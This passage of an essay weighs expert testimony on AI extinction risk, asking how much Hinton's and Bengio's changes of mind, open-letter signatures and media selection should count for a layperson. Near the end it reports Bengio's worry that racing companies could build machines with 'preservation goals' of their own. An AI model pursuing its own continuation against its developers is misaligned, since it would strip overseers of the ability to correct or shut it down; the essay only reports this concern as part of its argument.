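Many of the later signatures on open letters were even less independent. The Logic (2023) reported that in late May 2023 Ramón Brena, a retired AI researcher in Mexico, received an email from the Future of Life Institute's president with the subject line "Invitation to join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Brena had already signed the pause letter, so he may well have agreed anyway. But people who receive such an invitation learn what the most eminent scientists think before they decide, so hundreds of signatures collected this way deserve far less weight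 than hundreds of separate judgements.

For the same reason, "two laureates against one" is a poor argument for worrying. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, a layperson who knew how each group forms its opinions should not side with the creationists. One or two people who think carefully and independently could deserve more weight than a larger group that shares a mistake, even a group of a thousand signatories.

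### What a costly change of mind adds

People usually trust a warning more if it hurts the person who gives it. Goldman cites a study of published reports on cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, but only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies did. When a company's own study reaches an unfavourable conclusion about its drug, that conclusion is hard to attribute to the company's interests.

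Bengio's change of mind also made him question the value of his own work. He was therefore probably sincere, and he probably didn't believe in the danger because it was pleasant to believe. He could still be wrong about the danger.

Whether his reluctance also makes him more likely to be right depends on what it led him to do. The expert in the earlier example warns 60% of the time if the danger is real and 20% of the time if it isn't, so a warning has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the expert hates the conclusion and therefore examines every argument for it unusually hard, the two figures might fall to 30% and 5%, which would raise the ratio to 6. If the expert instead avoids the subject half the time, the figures fall to 30% and 10%, and the ratio is still 3.

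Bengio seems to have partly avoided the evidence for AI risk and partly tested it. He told Obsolete that he, like many people, "didn't really want to look in places that were not comfortable". That is avoidance, which adds no weight to his warning. But when ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures, which is closer to a hard test. His reluctance therefore adds some weight to what he says about the models' abilities, but less to what he says about conditional risk, because he did much of his reading on that after he was already worried.

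Hinton paid a smaller price, since he might soon have retired from Google anyway.

People who change their minds because of what AI models can do, as Hinton and Bengio did, can also give us evidence about those models that people who held the same view all along can't. David Krueger, Bengio's former student, had been worried for over a decade and would have warned about extinction in 2023 even if GPT-4 had been a disappointment, so his warning that year was almost no evidence about GPT-4. LeCun's calm was not much evidence about it either, since he had been just as calm in 2019.

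On the other hand, converts must have been wrong at least once, either before or after they changed their minds. Hinton told the *New York Times* he had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to WHDH. Krueger recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that when he discovered deep learning in 2012, his estimate fell in an afternoon from at least a century to a couple of decades.

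Goldman thinks that past records may be a layperson's best guide to which experts to trust, since laypeople can sometimes check predictions that only experts could make. Only an astronomer can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. If human-level AI arrives in the early 2030s, Krueger's forecast will look much better than those of his famous teachers. That would be a weak reason to listen to people who worried early, because one good forecast may be luck, and this one comes from his memory of 2012 rather than from a record made at the time.

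### Whose change of mind becomes famous?

A scientist who turns against his own invention makes a better news story than one whose views haven't changed. CP24's (2023) report on a talk Hinton gave that October described his year as a "crusade" and gave LeCun's disagreement half a sentence. Earlier critics of language models also had reason to feel overlooked. Margaret Mitchell, who used to help lead Google's work on AI ethics, complained that Hinton had passed over harms already happening and had kept silent about them while he was at Google, according to Fortune (2023).

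This kind of selection can make weak evidence look strong. If a field had 1,000 prominent researchers, each with a 1% chance per year of becoming alarmed for some bad reason, journalists would have about ten new converts to interview every year even if there were no danger. If another ten researchers became less worried for equally bad reasons and nobody interviewed them, readers would see a steady shift towards alarm when there was no overall shift.

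The objection is weaker against Hinton and Bengio than against a list of converts that someone has collected from the whole field. The Association for Computing Machinery had singled them out, with LeCun, four years before they spoke. Suppose that each of the three had a 10% chance of becoming alarmed for no good reason, and that these chances were independent. The probability that at least two of them would do so is less than 3%. (The true figure would be higher, because the same mistake could have affected more than one of them. And if two other eminent researchers had changed their minds instead, journalists would no doubt have found a grand title for them too.)

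Researchers who became less worried are much harder to find. Some probably exist, since the average probability that AI Impacts' respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes fell between 2022 and 2023, but few are known by name. Bengio is the obvious exception. Fortune reported his new optimism in January 2026 because he was already famous for being worried, and it would not have interviewed an obscure researcher who had become less worried.

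Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in May that Bengio still thought the race between companies could bring extinction closer by creating machines with "preservation goals" of their own. The two reports are compatible, because someone can think that a technical solution exists and still doubt that companies will use it. But a reader who saw only one would have a misleading idea of how worried Bengio was.

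### Does expertise in neural networks extend to their effects on society?

Mizrahi argues that an expert's opinion counts as evidence only if experts are significantly more likely to be right than novices. He cites the Brexit vote and recent American presidential elections as cases where professional commentators seem not to have met this standard. Nobody has shown that people who build neural networks meet it when they predict how neural networks will affect society.

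There is some evidence that expertise in deep learning isn't enough to judge the risks of superintelligence. Krueger remembers that soon after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, Bengio argued against the fears it raised by pointing out that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. Bengio was already one of the world's leading experts on deep learning when he made this poor argument. He more or less agrees that such expertise isn't enough. He told Obsolete that people have to read about the risks to understand them, and that five or ten years earlier he might have assumed that researchers could simply design smarter machines to be obedient.

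Bengio also accepts that AI researchers can't study machines more intelligent than people in their usual way, by running many controlled experiments before they draw a conclusion. He wrote in his August essay that the reasoning required is closer to what social scientists do, which suggests that social scientists should have at least as much say as he does.

Bengio is still worth listening to, because part of the question is about engineering. He separates the problem of building machines that do what people want, which he calls a machine learning question, from the problem of getting every company and country to use the safe method, even if it is slower and more expensive. Neural network researchers have authority on the first problem. Bengio would very likely know if a safe method were already well established, so his statement that nobody has one deserves a lot of weight.

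Expertise may also help slightly with predicting timelines. In 2025, AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 forecasting tournament had both given this far too low a chance, but the specialists were less wrong.

Bengio has more experience with AI policy than most computer scientists. He helped produce the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018, led a working group of the Global Partnership on AI from 2020 to 2022, and in November 2023 took charge of an international scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. Hinton has said he is not an expert on policy.

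In Bengio's poll, then, the two men's opinions should count most on P<sub>A</sub>, the chance that people will soon know how to build superhuman AI, and on the technical part of P<sub>C</sub>, the chance that such an AI will be dangerously misaligned. They should count much less on P<sub>B</sub>, whether someone will deliberately misuse such an AI, and on P<sub>D</sub>, whether society's defences will hold. LeCun's assurance that people would not build a system they knew was unsafe should also count for less, because it is a prediction about how companies and governments will behave.
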